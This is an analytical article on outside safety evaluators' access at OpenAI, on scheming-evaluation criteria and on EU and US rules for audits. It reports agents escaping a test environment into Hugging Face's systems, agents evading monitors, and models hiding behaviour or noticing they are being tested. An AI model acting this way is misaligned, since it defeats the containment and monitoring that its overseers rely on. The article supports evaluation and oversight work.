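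Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. If it found a serious problem in one of these models, it couldn't tell the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full version and could act on the finding.

### Does this meet OpenAI's September pledge?

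In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms fall short of that. Transluce says outright that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. (OpenAI's descriptions of its agreements with Apollo and Transluce both mention access to researchers.)

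The omission of Slack matters because messages written before anyone knew of a problem can be better evidence than interviews held afterward. They can show when staff first noticed something and whether a manager told them to carry on. An evaluator who can interview only approved people may also never learn who else to ask.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than METR wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had proposed a broad method for assessing alignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities within the one training run the agreement covers. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on the two sides agreeing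 on its scope.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the evaluators have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI makes a fair case that the pilot is useful, but doesn't show that it keeps Altman's promise, which didn't depend on standards already existing.

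The dispute sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Chen, the evaluators had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side had publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who is right.

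The scope matters because of what Apollo is supposed to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make:

1. Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it during internal use.
4. Anyone monitoring the model would detect reasoning about it.

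Records from part of one training run could give useful evidence about the first claim, but only for that part of the run. They would reveal little about the third, which covers everything the model did inside the company. If OpenAI chose which records of internal use to share, even a large clean set would be weak support for a claim of "never". Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

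### What tests of the finished model miss

Outside evaluators have often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity exercise got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development.

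Apollo gives three reasons why this is too late or too narrow. Some of the worst risks come from a company's internal use of a model, which can begin long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

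The point about timing is hard to dispute. A test that takes place after an attack can't prevent it, even if the tester holds the weights and has unlimited time. An early warning might have come from final tests of a previous model with the same tendencies, though that wouldn't have revealed a weakness in the later test environment. The weights are of little use for most of what an investigator would want to know afterwards:

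| Question about such an incident | Best evidence | Would the final weights answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did training reward the agents for breaking rules? | Training transcripts and rewards | No |
| When did the behaviour first appear? | Checkpoints and dated transcripts | No |
| How did the agents get out? | Network records and the set-up of the test environment | No |
| Did a monitor notice, and did anyone respond? | Monitoring records and staff interviews | No |
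| Would the released model do the same? | Realistic tests, perhaps with steering to reduce test awareness | Partly |

Testing only the final checkpoint can mislead. If later training removed a harmful behaviour, or only taught the model to hide it, a tester who saw nothing wrong wouldn't know the model had behaved that way earlier. With a series of checkpoints, the tester could run the same scenario on each one and see where the behaviour began and stopped. Training records from that period might then show what the model was being rewarded for.

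Records are hard to review because there are so many of them. Suppose a training run produced ten million transcripts, of which 100 show an agent trying to evade its monitors. An evaluator who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. To have a 95% chance, the evaluator would have to read about 300,000, by the rule of three. At two minutes each, that would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The evaluator therefore has to search with software or rely on the company's monitors to flag suspicious transcripts, and the monitors may have missed the important ones.

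Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They originally had two days and ended up with six. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as much worse than human researchers'. Access to the weights wouldn't have helped them much, because they needed more people, more days and a better way to search the transcripts.

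Apollo's argument doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have caught the attack, since they might have been examining a different model that week or might have read the relevant transcripts a month later. To stop an attack in progress, someone has to be watching the agents and have the authority to switch them off, which is a job for the company's own staff. Evaluators are better placed to check beforehand whether anyone is doing this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

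### The access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for describing an evaluator's access. Each combines access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

The time allowed is another aspect of access, because an evaluator who can freely examine a model's internals for two days may learn less than one who can only query it for two months.

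Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 through the ordinary API with no privileged information, which is clearly AL1 access. The access for METR's Frontier Risk Report was closest to AL2, because it included raw chains of thought, which an ordinary API doesn't return, and a lot of non-public information from the companies. If grey-box access requires log-probabilities or fine-tuning, the model access might be only AL1, but the information was well above that level.

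METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic don't fit the scale as well. METR saw an unusual amount of internal data but had restricted access to the unreleased models, so its access to information was at least AL2, but its access to models may have been lower. Goodfire may have the reverse, with deep access to models but much less information about how OpenAI makes decisions. For evaluations like these, separate ratings for information and model access would be more informative than a single level.

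AL3 requires both white-box access and comprehensive information. Even METR's employee-level access to Anthropic doesn't clearly qualify, because the architecture is off limits and the reported terms don't mention activations or gradients.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, but it doesn't require every developer to use outside evaluators. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code expects signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as internal ones, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

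The Code calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. After release, signatories are supposed to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought if it has one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide all of this through an API. The Code therefore comes close to setting a minimum for access to chains of thought and versions with few safeguards, but it sets none for activations, gradients or fine-tuning. A developer that withholds those can argue that they weren't appropriate for the test.

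The Code's guideline for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are longer, though Transluce's pilot runs over the December holidays. The six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident were much shorter, but they were spent investigating that incident, not doing a routine evaluation under the Code. O'Brien writes that evaluators including Apollo, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests.

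The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this if a developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. Article 92 lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations. "Further appropriate technical means" could plausibly cover a research API or a secure enclave, but a developer might contest that. Source code alone wouldn't be enough for white-box tests, which also need the weights. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

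California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires much less. Large developers have to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much outside evaluators were involved with a new model. The law doesn't require an audit or specify what an evaluator should be able to see. It mentions model weights only as something to protect from theft and tampering. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian approach.

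Laws of this kind could support a different kind of audit, which checks whether a company follows its published safety policy. An auditor could do much of this work with documents, system records and interviews, without examining the model's activations. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four agreements covers this kind of audit.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also links its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission demand access that a developer hasn't offered. METR, Apollo and the other evaluators have that right only if the Commission appoints them.
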